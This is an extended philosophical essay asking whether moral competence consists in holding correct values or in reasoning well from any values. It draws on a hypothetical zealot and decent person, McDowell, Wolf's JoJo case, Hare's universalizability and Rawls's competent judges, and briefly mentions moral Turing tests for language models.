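# What moral competence consists in: correct values, or a capacity to reason from any values

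## What the question asks

Moral competence is whatever ability makes someone good at judging what is right, wrong or permissible across a wide range of cases. A single good judgment is not enough, since anyone can get one case right by luck. People who agree on this still disagree about what the ability consists in. Some think it is a grasp of the correct moral answers, others think it is a skill of reasoning that a person could apply to any values, and some hold positions in between.

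One is a zealot who believes that people of foreign descent have no claim on anyone's help, and that a town does right to drive them out in winter. He has thought about this for years. He can state his principles, say which gives way when two of them conflict, and follow them to conclusions he dislikes. When he learns that his own grandmother was a foreigner, he decides that he must leave too, and packs his things. He also has his facts right, and does not believe that the foreigners poison wells. This last condition matters because people puzzled about what to do often need more facts or clearer concepts rather than ethical guidance, as the American philosopher Frankena (1973) observed in *Ethics*. A misinformed zealot would be a poor judge on any account, simply because he had his facts wrong.

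The other is a decent person in the same town. She can tell whether a promise to a friend still binds, when teasing has become cruel, and which of two sick neighbours needs her more. People who have watched her for years find almost nothing to correct. But when someone asks why she judged as she did, she says that anything else would have been wrong, or gives a reason that plainly doesn't fit the case she has just judged correctly.

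Neither of them is far from real life. In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, Bennett (1974) discussed the eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards, who defended eternal damnation by argument. Edwards held that a punishment should be exactly as bad as the crime. Because God is infinitely excellent, any crime against him is infinitely bad, so an infinite punishment fits and is "no more than infinite". Bennett thought this morality worse than Heinrich Himmler's, but credited Edwards with great intellectual energy. In *Toleration and Fanaticism*, Hare (1963) had a liberal argue against a fascist fanatic to find out how far moral reasoning reaches.

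A partial example of the decent person comes from Mark Twain, whom the philosopher Holton quotes at length in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*. When Twain was ten, he saw a man kill a slave with a lump of iron ore for doing something awkwardly. He believed that the man had a right to do it, but it seemed wrong to him anyway, "though why wrong I was not deep enough to explain". By his own account he had no aversion to slavery at that age, so he resembles the decent person at most in his response to this killing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003), people whom psychologists ask to defend their moral intuitions often find nothing to say. The entry counts this as reasoning badly, which it may well be, but that doesn't settle whether these people also judge badly.

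So which of the two is morally competent?

On the substantive view, moral competence is reliably grasping correct moral judgments or reasons. The decent person has it and the zealot doesn't, and his eloquence only makes him more dangerous. On the formal view, moral competence is the capacity to reason well from a set of values, whatever they are. The zealot has plenty of it. The decent person has it only if she does something like reasoning silently, which she may, since people often think things through without putting any of it into words. On the mixed view, moral competence requires both a capacity to reason and at least some correct values. The zealot is incompetent because he lacks those values. Whether the decent person is competent depends on how much of her reasoning she must be able to explain when asked, so someone who holds this view could judge both of them incompetent.

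The zealot's reasoning has no obvious flaw. Frankena took a typical pattern of moral reasoning from Plato's *Crito*, where Socrates starts from a general principle (never harm anyone), adds a fact (escaping from prison would harm the state) and concludes that he ought not to escape. The zealot follows the same pattern by starting from "nobody owes foreigners shelter", adding that this family is foreign and turning them away. On one reading sketched in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle thought that vicious people reason just as virtuous people do, but towards things that only seem good. Kant, on a common interpretation, thought that moral reasoning has its own structure, built around asking whether everyone could act on the intention in question. If he was right, the zealot may be reasoning badly.

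### Competence and performance

The linguist Chomsky (1965) distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of her language, from performance, her use of it in actual situations. A tired native speaker of English may say "the keys to the cabinet is on the table", even though she knows English and would wince if she heard a recording. Chomsky attributed such errors to things like memory limits, distraction and shifts of attention, and remarked that ordinary speech is full of false starts and changes of plan. Performance can also be better than competence, as when a tourist uses a phrasebook to produce a flawless Hungarian sentence without knowing any Hungarian.

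Moral performance, meaning the judgments or answers a person actually produces, is evidence about moral competence, but it can mislead in either direction. A nurse with excellent judgment may misread a family's wishes at the end of a double shift, and her advice is still worth seeking. A child who repeats her father's verdicts is right whenever he is, but she won't know how to judge a case he hasn't already judged.

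A person's record of moral judgments is the only evidence of her moral competence. Chomsky described the linguist's problem as working back from the data of performance to the underlying system that the speaker uses, and anyone who wants to know how good a person is at moral judgment has the same problem. A decent person's record is impressive because it is long and many of the cases were new to her, so neither luck nor parroting explains it well.

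The comparison with language fails when we ask whether a moral outlook is itself mistaken. Linguists do not grade languages, and what counts as a mistake depends on which language someone is speaking, so a Dutch speaker is not a failed speaker of German. On the formal view, the zealot is fluent in a different moral language, while on the substantive view he is speaking the common one badly. The study of grammar gives us no way to choose between these descriptions. In Hannibal, Missouri, where Twain grew up, local preachers taught that God approved of slavery, and nobody argued otherwise in the boy's hearing. Agreement that wide would settle a question of local usage, but it did not make slavery right.

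### Two senses of "moral"

Frankena pointed out that "moral" has two uses. It can mean "right" or "good", the opposite of "immoral", or it can mean "pertaining to morality", the opposite of "nonmoral", as it does in "moral problem" and "moral code".

Confusing two senses of "moral" makes the zealot seem both very good and hopeless at moral judgment, though the argument for each conclusion starts from something true. In the first sense, "moral" is opposed to "nonmoral", and moral judgments concern what people owe one another, as distinct from what is prudent, legal or polite. The zealot spends his days making such judgments, backs them with moral reasons and seldom slips, so he seems very good at moral judgment. In the second sense, "moral" means the opposite of "immoral". There is nothing moral in this sense about wanting a family out in the snow, so he seems never to make a moral judgment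 on the questions he cares about most, and therefore to be hopeless at it.

In "moral competence", "moral" must mean "pertaining to morality", because it names the field in which someone is or isn't competent, as "medical" does in "medical competence". This reading doesn't prove the formal view right, since the two views can still disagree about what being good at morality requires. The substantive view treats moral judgment like medicine, where a doctor who reasons well from false physiology is not a good doctor. The formal view treats it like advocacy, where someone who argues well from an unjust statute is still a good lawyer.

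Denying that the zealot has a morality at all is a poor way of showing that he is morally incompetent, because someone with no morality is not bad at it, just as someone who has never played chess is not a bad chess player. Philosophers also disagree about what counts as a morality. They spent some three decades from the 1950s looking for the conditions that a code must meet to be a moral one, and Stich (2019), in *The Quest for the Boundaries of Morality*, finds nothing close to consensus on any of their proposals. Frankena suggested that a morality must involve considering how actions affect other people, from those people's point of view, though not necessarily all other people. This rules out pure egoism but, as Stich notes, not "Nazi ethics", which required a person to consider the effects of his actions on fellow Germans. It admits the zealot for the same reason. Kurt Baier's stricter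 demand, that moral rules be for the good of everyone alike, would presumably exclude him.

Researchers also confuse the two senses. The psychologist Elliot Turiel and his followers tested whether children distinguish moral rules from conventional ones by asking, for instance, whether pushing someone off a swing would still be wrong at another school, or if the principal allowed it. A child who thinks it would be wrong regardless has made a moral judgment rather than a conventional one, but the test doesn't show whether that judgment is true. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* cites researchers in this tradition who write as if they had shown that it is.

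### Moral truth and moral motivation

A moral realist holds that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them, and an anti-realist denies this. Their dispute is separate from the one about competence. In *Moral judgement*, Cullity (2011) distinguishes the question of what kind of mental state a moral judgment is (a belief, or something noncognitive such as an attitude) from the question of what it is to possess the virtue of moral judgement. Realists and anti-realists can each take any of the three views of competence, although the same view raises different problems for each.

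The substantive view seems to suit realists best, since they can say that a correct judgment is one that fits the moral facts. They must then explain how anyone comes to track those facts, especially a decent person who can't articulate their reasons, and how other people, without already knowing the answers, could recognise someone who tracks them well. Anti-realists can hold the view too. Bennett said that all he could mean by a "bad morality" was one whose principles he deeply disapproved of, and that he could not prove his own to be better. Someone who uses moral terms in this way can call the zealot incompetent without believing in moral facts, but the zealot can say the same in return, and there is then no independent fact to settle the disagreement.

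Anti-realists may find the formal view more comfortable, since it requires no correct answers. But it leaves them no basis for saying that the zealot lacks any part of moral competence. They also still need standards of good reasoning, and anyone who doubts that there are facts about what people ought to do may struggle to accept that there are facts about how people ought to think. A realist who takes the formal view will compare the zealot to a skilled and careful eighteenth-century chemist who was wrong about combustion. She then has to explain why anyone should prize a competence that people can have while being so wrong about morality.

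On the mixed view, a realist must explain why competence requires some moral truths and not others. An anti-realist needs a basis other than moral facts for the required values. Perhaps they are the values people must share to argue about morality with each other at all, but then calling someone competent starts to look like saying they belong to our group.

Moral competence also needs to be distinguished from motivation. In Twain's novel, Huck Finn is travelling by raft with his friend Jim, who is escaping from slavery, and becomes convinced that he ought to turn Jim in. He sets off to do it, meets two slave hunters, and lies to protect Jim instead. On Bennett's reading, every reason Huck can think of favours betrayal, but he acts on sympathy. Huck would then be judging wrongly while acting rightly, so he would not be a model for the decent person, whose judgments are right. Holton disputes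 this reading. Twain introduced the episode to audiences as a collision between "a sound heart & a deformed conscience", and Holton thinks the heart's motive is one that Huck himself can recognise as moral. If Holton is right, some of what is good in Huck is part of his moral understanding.

The opposite case is more familiar. A woman sees clearly that she ought to report a friend's fraud, and doesn't. Philosophers call this akrasia, acting against one's own best judgment, and her judgment may be excellent. Some philosophers think that a sincere moral judgment always brings at least a little motivation, but it would take a further argument to show that competent judges therefore act well. In *Discerning What Matters*, a critique of how researchers test language models, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues instead include action in moral competence, which they define as the ability to act in accordance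 with moral principles. This doesn't settle the earlier disagreement, because the definition leaves open whose principles count, and on Bennett's reading Huck acts against his own principles but in accordance with Bennett's.

### What hangs on the answer

Frankena remarked that people advise, instruct, judge and criticise in moral matters as well as act. Someone who needs advice and holds the substantive view should go to the decent person and accept that the advice will come without an explanation. On the formal view, the better adviser is whoever can reason well from the client's values. The decent person cannot do this aloud, but the zealot could if he were willing to set his own premises aside. The choice between the views also affects blame, because if only the morally competent deserve it, the substantive view may excuse the zealot.

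A conversation with a machine shows its performance, meaning its verdicts and any reasons it gives for them. Kilov and colleagues complain that existing tests of language models concentrate on the verdicts and neglect the reasoning. A moral Turing test lets judges hear both. The machine passes if judges discussing morality with it cannot tell it from a person better than by chance. The judges can check whether an argument is coherent without sharing its premises, but they have little besides their own moral views for checking whether a verdict is correct. The zealot would do much better in such a conversation than the decent person, who would have almost nothing to say.

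## Competence as getting moral matters right

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguished cleverness from practical wisdom. Cleverness is the ability to work out what will achieve a goal and then do it. It serves any goal, so a clever person with a good aim deserves praise, and one with a bad aim is only cunning. Practical wisdom is the ability to deliberate well about how to live. It includes cleverness but also requires a good aim, so the zealot is clever without being practically wise. Aristotle held that "virtue makes us aim at the right mark" and practical wisdom finds the means.

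Aristotle holds that no one can be practically wise about bad ends. He argues that reasoning about what to do starts from a thought like "since the best thing is such-and-such", and that only a good person sees what the best thing is, because vice makes people mistaken about their starting points. Careful reasoning therefore won't help a zealot much, since he will carry his initial mistake through to his conclusion.

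This argument doesn't quite show that the zealot lacks moral competence. Cleverness, as Aristotle describes it, is a talent for finding means, but the zealot also decides which of his principles gives way when two of them conflict, and he applies them to himself. A defender of the formal view can agree that a talent for means isn't moral competence and still claim that this wider ability is. Aristotle's claim that only good people see the right starting points does count against the formal view, but in these chapters he asserts it more than he argues for it.

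Aristotle thought virtue required both good ends and skill in deliberation, which puts him close to the mixed view. He distinguished virtue in the strict sense from natural virtue, such as the courage or generosity that some children have from birth. Without intelligence, these traits can do harm, just as a strong man who can't see falls harder than a weak one. Defenders of the substantive view can still draw on his idea that nobody who is wrong about what matters is good at moral thinking.

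### Seeing what a situation requires

The philosopher McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, turned that idea into an account of moral knowledge. A kind person, in his example, reliably behaves kindly when a situation requires it. She does so because the situation requires it, not from instinct like a lioness defending her cubs, so she must be aware of the requirement. McDowell concludes that she has a reliable sensitivity to a certain kind of requirement, "a sort of perceptual capacity", and that she knows what she detects with it.

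McDowell thinks that all the virtues draw on this one complex sensitivity, and that "kind" and "fair" are names for different things people do with it. Suppose a teacher could spare a boy's feelings by giving him a prize that a girl in his class has won. A teacher attentive only to feelings would wrongly give it to him, even though the girl has a right to it. If kindness is a virtue and virtues lead only to right conduct, a kind teacher has to notice rights as well as feelings, and to tell which of them matters here. The same argument applies to every virtue, because considerations belonging to any one can turn up alongside those belonging to any other. The zealot may be gentle with his neighbours' children, but on this account he doesn't fully possess even kindness, since he can't tell when a foreign child has a claim on him. By the same standard hardly anyone fully possesses any virtue,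 so it is probably best to treat McDowell's virtuous person as an ideal that real people approach.

McDowell also holds that no list of rules captures what such a person knows. However subtle the list, its author will eventually meet a case where applying it mechanically seems wrong to her, even though she hasn't changed her mind about anything. For example, the rule "Keep your promises unless that would do serious harm" would require a man to keep a promise he made at six never to have another best friend. She could add an exception for children, but other cases would eventually require more exceptions.

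A natural objection is that someone who judges without a rule has nothing to be consistent with, so her judgments are just a series of reactions. McDowell replies with an example from Wittgenstein. A pupil learns to add 2, writes out the series correctly as far as 1000, and then continues 1004, 1008, convinced that he is going on as before. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits this continuation as well as the normal one, and he would say "I'm adding 2 each time" in either case. Even in arithmetic, then, having a formula does not guarantee that someone will go on correctly. People manage it because they share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing again. McDowell argues that if arithmetic rests on this shared sense, it is no special defect in moral judgment to rest on it too. Children learn morality from a few examples and some talk about them, then cope with cases nobody has shown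 them, and supposing that they have guessed a hidden formula does not make this any less remarkable.

This removes an objection to the claim that no list of rules can fully capture morality, but it doesn't prove the claim. A utilitarian thinks one rule is enough, namely that the right act is always the one that produces the most welfare. When that rule strikes people as wrong, she will say that those people are mistaken. McDowell suggests in a footnote that the wish for such a rule comes from a kind of vertigo that people feel when they notice how little holds their practices in place. That might explain why someone would want utilitarianism to be true, but it doesn't show that utilitarianism is false.

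A decent person can count as morally competent whether or not morality has a complete set of rules. If there is no such set, nobody can fault her for failing to state it. If there is one, she may be following it without knowing what it is, as speakers, on Chomsky's account, follow rules of grammar that they could not write down. A utilitarian can therefore also hold the substantive view, and say that competent judges are those who reliably judge as the utilitarian principle requires, even if they have never heard of it.

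McDowell says explicitly that a kind person need not be articulate and may not even have the concept of kindness. She need only think of what she does as "the thing to do", and a more theoretical onlooker can classify her actions by virtue. The decent person who says that anything else would have been wrong has said about as much as McDowell requires.

Her other habit, offering a reason that plainly doesn't fit, is harder to reconcile with the substantive view. McDowell thinks a virtuous person acts for a reason because she sees one fact, out of all those in front of her, as the one that matters. One of his examples is a person who misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend in trouble. If she sees the situation as a virtuous person does, her friend's trouble silences the attraction of the party, which for now gives her no reason to go, rather than a weaker one. Suppose she says afterwards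 that she stayed away because she dislikes the music. Either she has misdescribed what moved her, or her friend's trouble had nothing to do with it. People who know her can often tell which. If she stays with friends in trouble whatever the music, and puts up with terrible music when nobody needs her, then she is good at noticing what matters and bad at reporting it. The substantive view is compatible with poor explanations like hers, provided that her judgments change when the morally important facts change.

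McDowell's virtuous person also acts on what she sees, which good judgment doesn't strictly require. When the woman who knows she ought to report her friend's fraud doesn't report it, he would say that some contrary desire has clouded her view of the situation, so she doesn't see quite what a virtuous person would. He offered this only as an idea that nobody should dismiss out of hand. An account of moral judgment alone can keep the sensitivity without guaranteeing that the person acts on it.

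### JoJo

McDowell describes a person who perceives what morality requires. In *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, Wolf (1987) considers whether someone who can't perceive this at all is responsible for what he does.

Wolf was arguing against what she called deep-self views, and she found versions of them in Harry Frankfurt, Gary Watson and Charles Taylor. On these views, people are responsible for an action if it comes from their will and their will comes from their deeper self, roughly the values they stand by when they reflect. The views have some attractive results. Sider notes in *Wolf on Freedom* that they explain why a kleptomaniac isn't acting freely, since he steals because of a desire he would rather not have. They also explain why small children, who don't yet have deep selves, aren't free.

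Wolf's counterexample to deep-self views is JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator, Jo the First. JoJo receives a special education, accompanies his father on his daily rounds and takes him as a model. As an adult, he sends people to prison, to death or to the torture chamber on a whim. Nobody forces him to, and when he asks himself whether he wants to be this sort of person, he answers with a resounding yes. A deep-self view therefore counts him as fully responsible. Wolf thinks it "dubious at best" that he is, because he had no control over his upbringing and it is unclear whether anyone with that childhood could have turned out differently.

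If Wolf is right about JoJo, the deep-self views have left something out. Ordinary people must have something that JoJo lacks, but it can't be control over who they fundamentally are, because they did not choose their deeper selves either. A woman who asks whether she really accepts what her parents taught her does so with a mind that her parents and teachers helped to form. Giving her a still deeper self to check the first one would only raise the same question again.

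Wolf answers that responsibility consists of more than kinds of control. People may also need "simply to be a certain way", whether or not they ever had the power to be so. They need to be sane, in a sense she takes from the M'Naghten rule. Under this old English legal test, a sane person knows what he is doing and whether it is right or wrong. Wolf broadens this into an ability to recognise and appreciate the world for what it is, including its moral features. JoJo understands exactly what a torture chamber does to people but can't see that it is wrong to put them there.

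The argument depends heavily on our agreeing with Wolf about JoJo, and she thought that people would agree before taking up any theory. Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, examined experimental data on what people think about him and concluded that the data do not seem to support her. Wolf therefore needs a reason for excusing JoJo besides the claim that everyone already does, although the data don't show that he is responsible, since ordinary opinion could be wrong.

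### Blaming someone who cannot see

The philosophers T. M. Scanlon and Matthew Talbert can grant that JoJo is blind to moral reasons and still think that we may blame him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* classes both as attributionists, who think that people can be blamed for an action if it reflects their own judgments about what counts as a reason for what. Scanlon denies that people are excused by a bad upbringing, or by the fact that nobody could expect them to recognise what they were doing as wrong.

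JoJo makes many judgments about reasons. He thinks that his boredom is a reason to have a man whipped, and that the man's pain is no reason to stop. Neither thought contains any moral concept, so he can have both without understanding morality. The man has grounds to resent JoJo, who knew the whipping hurt and treated his pain as nothing. In *Unwitting Wrongdoers and the Role of Moral Disagreement in Blame*, Talbert holds that blame typically responds to what makes an action objectionable from the blamer's own point of view, such as the agent's low estimate of other people's interests. An action can express that estimate even if the agent's ignorance is not his fault.

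Wolf's allies have three arguments for excusing JoJo, all set out in the encyclopedia. The first is that blame hurts, and it seems unfair to blame someone who could not reasonably have been expected to do better. The second is that to blame someone is to demand something of them, and as Watson argued, a demand loses its point when the person it is addressed to can't understand it. The third, from the philosophers Neil Levy and David Shoemaker, is that failing to respect people isn't always disrespecting them. A hiker who picnics on a burial ground, thinking it is a meadow, fails to show respect for the dead but doesn't hold them in contempt.

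The comparison with the hiker does little to help JoJo, however, because the hiker doesn't know about the graves, while JoJo can hear the screaming and fails to see that it ought to stop him. Levy and Shoemaker think that this kind of ignorance also matters, since blameworthy contempt requires a grasp of the norms one is violating. But it is at least no longer obvious that JoJo resembles an innocent blunderer.

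The argument about demands looks weaker still if blame can be a protest, as Talbert (2012), in *Moral Competence, Moral Blame, and Protest*, and several other attributionists understand it. A prisoner who curses JoJo from her cell may know that he will never understand what he has done. She can still be right to refuse to let it pass as acceptable, for her own sake and for the sake of other prisoners.

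The remaining objection, about fairness, seems to me the hardest to answer, at least when blame goes beyond resentment to things like punishment and demands for remorse. Watson ended up between the two camps. He distinguished saying that an action reveals what someone is like from holding him to account for it, and thought that fairness limits only the second. On this view JoJo really would be cruel, which is a serious criticism, but it wouldn't follow that we may make the usual demands of him. Scanlon and Talbert disagree, because they think that if the cruelty is his, he is open to blame for it.

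Wolf acknowledges that her view gives less than full responsibility to the slaveowners of the 1850s, the Nazis of the 1930s and many male chauvinists of her father's generation, because their societies strongly encouraged what they did. This seems to have the unwelcome implication that the more thoroughly a society teaches people to do evil, the less anyone may blame them for it. She can soften this by reducing blame only for people who were unable to see better, not for those who merely failed to, but it is hard to tell the two groups apart. The killing that Twain witnessed as a boy seemed wrong to him despite what his town taught, and perhaps more of the adults there could have recognised such wrongs too.

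Scanlon and Talbert must accept that it can be right to blame people who never had a real chance to know better and who can't understand what their accusers are saying. They also have to explain why we shouldn't blame a tiger. Their answer is that a tiger makes no judgments about reasons, so it doesn't judge that someone's pain is no reason to stop. And if blame responds to what is objectionable from the blamer's point of view, the zealot's blame has the same structure as anyone else's. When he blames the decent person for hiding a foreign family in her barn, he objects to how much weight she gave their interests. We can call his blame misplaced only if we say he is wrong about how much their interests matter.

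### Blame and competence are different things

The encyclopedia defines moral competence as the ability to recognise and respond to moral considerations, and discusses whether blame requires it. This dispute is mostly about that question, rather than about whether the substantive view of competence is true. Talbert and Wolf can agree that JoJo is morally incompetent, even though Talbert thinks he deserves blame and Wolf thinks his incompetence means he doesn't fully deserve it.

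Wolf's condition also demands less than the substantive view. It requires a minimally sufficient ability to recognise what is right, which a person can have and fail to use, whereas the substantive view requires reliably getting it right. If blame required that reliability, only people who rarely made moral mistakes could be blamed for them. Most ordinary wrongdoers have the ability Wolf requires but don't use it reliably. For example, a man who cheats his sister out of her inheritance, and persuades himself that she never needed the money, is a poor moral judge on the substantive view, but Wolf would blame him because he could have recognised that it was wrong.

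The zealot is plainly incompetent on the substantive view. Whether Wolf would excuse him depends on whether he could ever have come to see that foreigners have a claim on his help, which his description leaves out. If years of honest thought and the discovery about his grandmother haven't brought him to see it, perhaps he can't. But his incompetence on the substantive view doesn't depend on the answer, since a person can be bad at something even if he couldn't have been better.

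JoJo's case therefore gives the substantive view only limited support. If Wolf is right, responsible people need some capacity to grasp moral truth, and consistency with their own values can't replace it. But this doesn't show that moral competence consists only of this capacity, or that a decent judge of moral questions who can't explain her answers lacks nothing. Some philosophers say she lacks moral understanding, a grasp of why the right answers are right.

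### Who counts as competent

On the substantive view, we seem to need to know which judgments are correct before we can tell who is competent. But if we already knew which judgments were correct, we would hardly need competent judges. John Rawls tried to avoid this problem by describing competent judges without mentioning their verdicts.

Part of the reply is that what competence is and how to detect it are separate questions. A good doctor is one who reliably gets diagnoses right, even if nobody can tell good doctors from bad ones. Patients who want to tell them apart could look at a doctor's record on cases where the answer is already clear, and trust her on the others if she did well. People do something similar with moral advice. They take a difficult question to the aunt who saw through a dishonest son-in-law and was fair about the will, without first working out the answer themselves.

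Judging competence by track record works better in medicine than in morality. Patients recover or die whatever the doctor believes, but no comparable outcome tests a moral verdict. We can check a moral judge only against cases that seem clear to us. A town that finds it clear that God approves of slavery will choose moral advisers who agree, and will rate their records as excellent.

McDowell would reject the demand for a neutral test. He thinks that no one can demonstrate the rationality of virtue to someone who shares none of its ways of seeing, and that people who find this alarming have forgotten that the same is true of deduction. We could offer only more arguments to a person who found no logical argument compelling. Within moral life, he says, we still have ways to persuade someone. If they fail to see that a joke was cruel, we can describe it again from the victim's side, or talk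 about what cruelty is and why it matters. This doesn't force agreement as a proof does, but he insists that it is an appeal to reason.

I don't think this answers the objection. The zealot can also say "Don't you see?" and redescribe cases just as patiently. McDowell's argument leaves room for moral knowledge that nobody can prove to an outsider, but it gives us no way to tell who has it. In a footnote he deliberately leaves open whether a whole moral framework might be the wrong one. Elsewhere he recommends humility, because moral reality is very hard to see clearly and selfish fantasy distorts our view of it. That suggests distrusting judgments that happen to suit the judge, which we can do without already knowing the right answers. This is a good check, but it doesn't catch the zealot, who has just lost his home because of his principles.

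So the substantive view gives no neutral procedure for identifying competent judges. This is a drawback for anyone choosing an adviser, but it is not a reason to think the view false, because moral competence may be hard to recognise.

### The luck of a good upbringing

On the substantive view, the decent person and the zealot may differ in competence because one had sensible parents and the other had dreadful ones. Sider points out that this is odd in Wolf's version of the view. A good upbringing and a bad one may shape a child in much the same way, by example and encouragement and without her consent, yet only the bad one takes away her freedom, and only because what it taught was wrong.

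Wolf's argument already includes a reply. Nobody creates herself from nothing, so if luck in one's formation ruled out responsibility, nobody would be responsible. JoJo differs from a person with a kind father in that he ended up unable to see how things are. Knowledge can depend on luck in a similar way. Two children may each believe what their parents tell them about the shape of the earth, but only the one with the better-informed parents ends up knowing its shape.

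The complaint about unfairness is mainly about blame. It seems harsh to condemn a man for the effects of his childhood. It isn't harsh in the same way to call him a poor judge, just as it isn't unfair to say that someone who never had a lesson plays the violin badly. The formal view doesn't do much better on fairness, because people also learn to reason from parents and teachers they didn't choose, and some are too hungry or frightened as children to learn much.

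Luck raises a different problem for the decent person herself. If she had grown up in the zealot's house, she might now share his views about foreigners and feel just as sure of them. Once she realises this, she has to ask how sure she should be of her own views. She can reply that the same is true of much of what she knows, including the shape of the earth, and that she doesn't give that up. But sailors and astronomers can correct a mistaken geography lesson without relying on anything her parents told her. If her parents had misled her about what people owe to strangers, she would have to look for the mistake using her own sense of right and wrong, which might contain that mistake.

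## Competence as reasoning well from any values

A woman who suspects that her upbringing misled her can still check how she reasons. She can ask whether her principles conflict, whether she applies them to herself as strictly as to her neighbours, and whether the facts support her conclusions. She can do this without already knowing what is right. On the formal view, someone who does it well is morally competent, whatever values she was raised with.

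The view starts from the familiar observation that people can judge moral reasoning separately from the values behind it. Suppose a Catholic and a utilitarian teach an ethics course together. They disagree about assisted dying but agree about the quality of most of their students' essays on it. Both mark down a student who argues that killing is always wrong and then defends bombing a city without noticing the contradiction. Both might give the top mark to an essay whose conclusion one of them finds appalling. Bennett similarly credited Jonathan Edwards with great intellectual energy while condemning his morality. People also notice bad reasoning on their own side. A man who opposes slavery only because his uncle did has the right verdict, but other abolitionists would be unwise to rely on his judgment in a hard case.

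If people with opposed values can recognise good moral reasoning in each other, they seem to share a standard for it that doesn't depend on their conclusions. They could then identify competent judges without first settling which judgments are correct, which would avoid the substantive view's circularity.

The example is weaker support for the formal view than it seems, because the two teachers may be marking by values they share. They disagree about assisted dying but agree that cruelty is bad and that a patient's wishes matter. An essay arguing that doctors may kill any patient whose surname begins with Q could be consistent, yet both teachers would fail it. A defender of the formal view has to explain what is wrong with that essay without relying on values that only some people hold.

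### Prescribing for every like case

Consistency alone is a weak requirement, since a landlord who believes that landlords may do as they like with tenants can apply that principle consistently for years. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare argued that the moral use of "ought" commits people to more than they realise, because moral judgments have two features, which Lemasters sets out in *Hare on Universalizability*. They are universalizable, meaning that anyone who makes a moral judgment about one case must make the same judgment about every case that is like it in the relevant respects. They are also prescriptive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains that, on Hare's account, "Anna ought to leave" entails the imperative "Let Anna leave", so nobody can sincerely accept the first without wanting Anna to leave.

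Hare's main example concerns three people, A, B and C, here called Anna, Ben and Clara. Anna owes money to Ben, Ben owes money to Clara, and the law allows creditors to have their debtors imprisoned. Anna won't pay, and Ben is inclined to think that he ought to have her imprisoned. If he ought to, so ought anyone in his position, and Clara is in that position towards him. Ben's judgment therefore commits him to "Clara ought to have me imprisoned", which in turn commits him to "Let Clara have me imprisoned". But Ben loathes the thought of prison and can't sincerely accept that, so he must give up his judgment about Anna.

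Ben doesn't give it up out of fear of Clara. The argument works just as well if she doesn't exist, since he need only imagine a case in which he is the debtor. Hare asks what Ben says now, as himself, about a case in which he is the one going to prison. If Hare asked instead what Ben would say in Anna's place, Ben could answer that he would complain, as any debtor would, and that this has no bearing on what he thinks now.

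Besides logic, the argument needs the facts about the debts, Ben's dislike of prison, and enough imagination for him to take Anna's dislike of it as seriously as his own. Hare therefore denied that any substantive moral judgment follows from universalizability alone. Two people could use his method equally well and reach different conclusions because they had different inclinations, as a defender of the formal view would expect.

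Ben can escape the argument in several ways. He can say that he ought to imprison Anna but that Clara has no business imprisoning him, or that Clara ought to imprison him although he hopes she won't. Hare thinks that in either case Ben has stopped using "ought" as people use it in moral discussion, and can't claim to have justified himself morally. Ben can also decline to make any moral judgment and just have Anna locked up, and Hare admits that he can't stop Ben by argument. Or Ben can accept prison for himself too, as the zealot accepted exile when he learned about his grandmother. Someone who does this passes Hare's test, though Hare calls him a fanatic.

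Most people in Ben's position would look for a difference between the two debts. Perhaps Anna gambled her money away, while Ben spent his on medicine. Hare allows Ben to cite this difference if he would accept prison in an imagined case where he is the gambler. Ben can't cite the mere fact that he is Ben and she is Anna. This test rules out a lot of special pleading, and we can apply it to Ben without knowing whether it is right to imprison debtors.

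Alasdair MacIntyre objected that Hare had mistaken one kind of morality for all of morality. As Lemasters recounts, MacIntyre borrowed an example from Sartre, in which a young Frenchman during the Second World War must either join the Free French or stay with his mother. He might decide that he ought to go but not think that everyone in his situation ought to. MacIntyre's other example was Captain Oates, who walked out into the Antarctic snow to die. Oates's act was admirable, but it sounds wrong to say that he ought to have done it, because that implies that anyone in his place who stayed in the tent would have failed in a duty. MacIntyre concluded that the demand for universal judgments expresses the liberal political ideal of holding everyone to the same standard, and that liberals have built this ideal into the word "moral".

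Don Locke answered part of this by arguing that the young Frenchman can think another man does wrong by staying with his mother and still not blame him for it. His reluctance to blame therefore doesn't show that his judgment applies only to himself. But Locke also thought Hare's principle trivial, because it seems to amount to saying that cases are alike unless they are different. If the young man thinks he ought to go because he sincerely believes in going, then someone who sincerely believes in staying is in a different situation, and under Hare's principle each may do as he believes.

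If any difference between people may count as relevant, Hare's test is neutral, but almost everyone passes it. For Ben to fail, Hare has to require him to consider the debt from Anna's side and give her interests the same weight as his own. Most people will think this a good requirement, but a nobleman who believes that commoners' interests count for less will see it as a moral demand he doesn't accept, not as a rule of logic. Hare can reply that the nobleman isn't making moral judgments at all, but that is the use of "moral" that MacIntyre complained about.

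### Rawls's competent judges

Hare tested judgments, whereas Rawls had tried twelve years earlier, in his first published article, to describe the people whose judgments are worth having. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) proposed to find principles for settling conflicts of interest roughly as logicians find principles for weighing evidence. He would collect the judgments that competent people make with confidence about ordinary cases, then look for principles that would produce the same judgments if someone applied them deliberately. A good fit would be one reason to accept the principles. The method would be circular if "competent" meant "accepts these principles", so Rawls refused to define competent judges by their principles or by their verdicts on particular cases.

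He defined them by four traits instead. They have at least normal intelligence. They know the facts of the case and what an average intelligent person knows about the world. They are reasonable, meaning they respect evidence, look for reasons on both sides, stay willing to reconsider, and try to allow for their own biases. Finally, they have what Rawls called "sympathetic knowledge" of the interests in conflict.

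The first three traits seem free of moral content. Rawls chose them because they help people find things out in any field, and he contrasted them with the criteria of ideologies, which reserve the knowledge of justice for some race, class or institution. Even so, respect for evidence is enough to undermine some moral arguments. The Inquisition defended itself by claiming that heretics increased the number of the damned, and Rawls objected that no evidence acceptable in ordinary inductive reasoning supports this belief. An inquisitor can't answer that he has different values, because the objection is to his facts. The objection would fail, though, if he had good evidence about who is damned.

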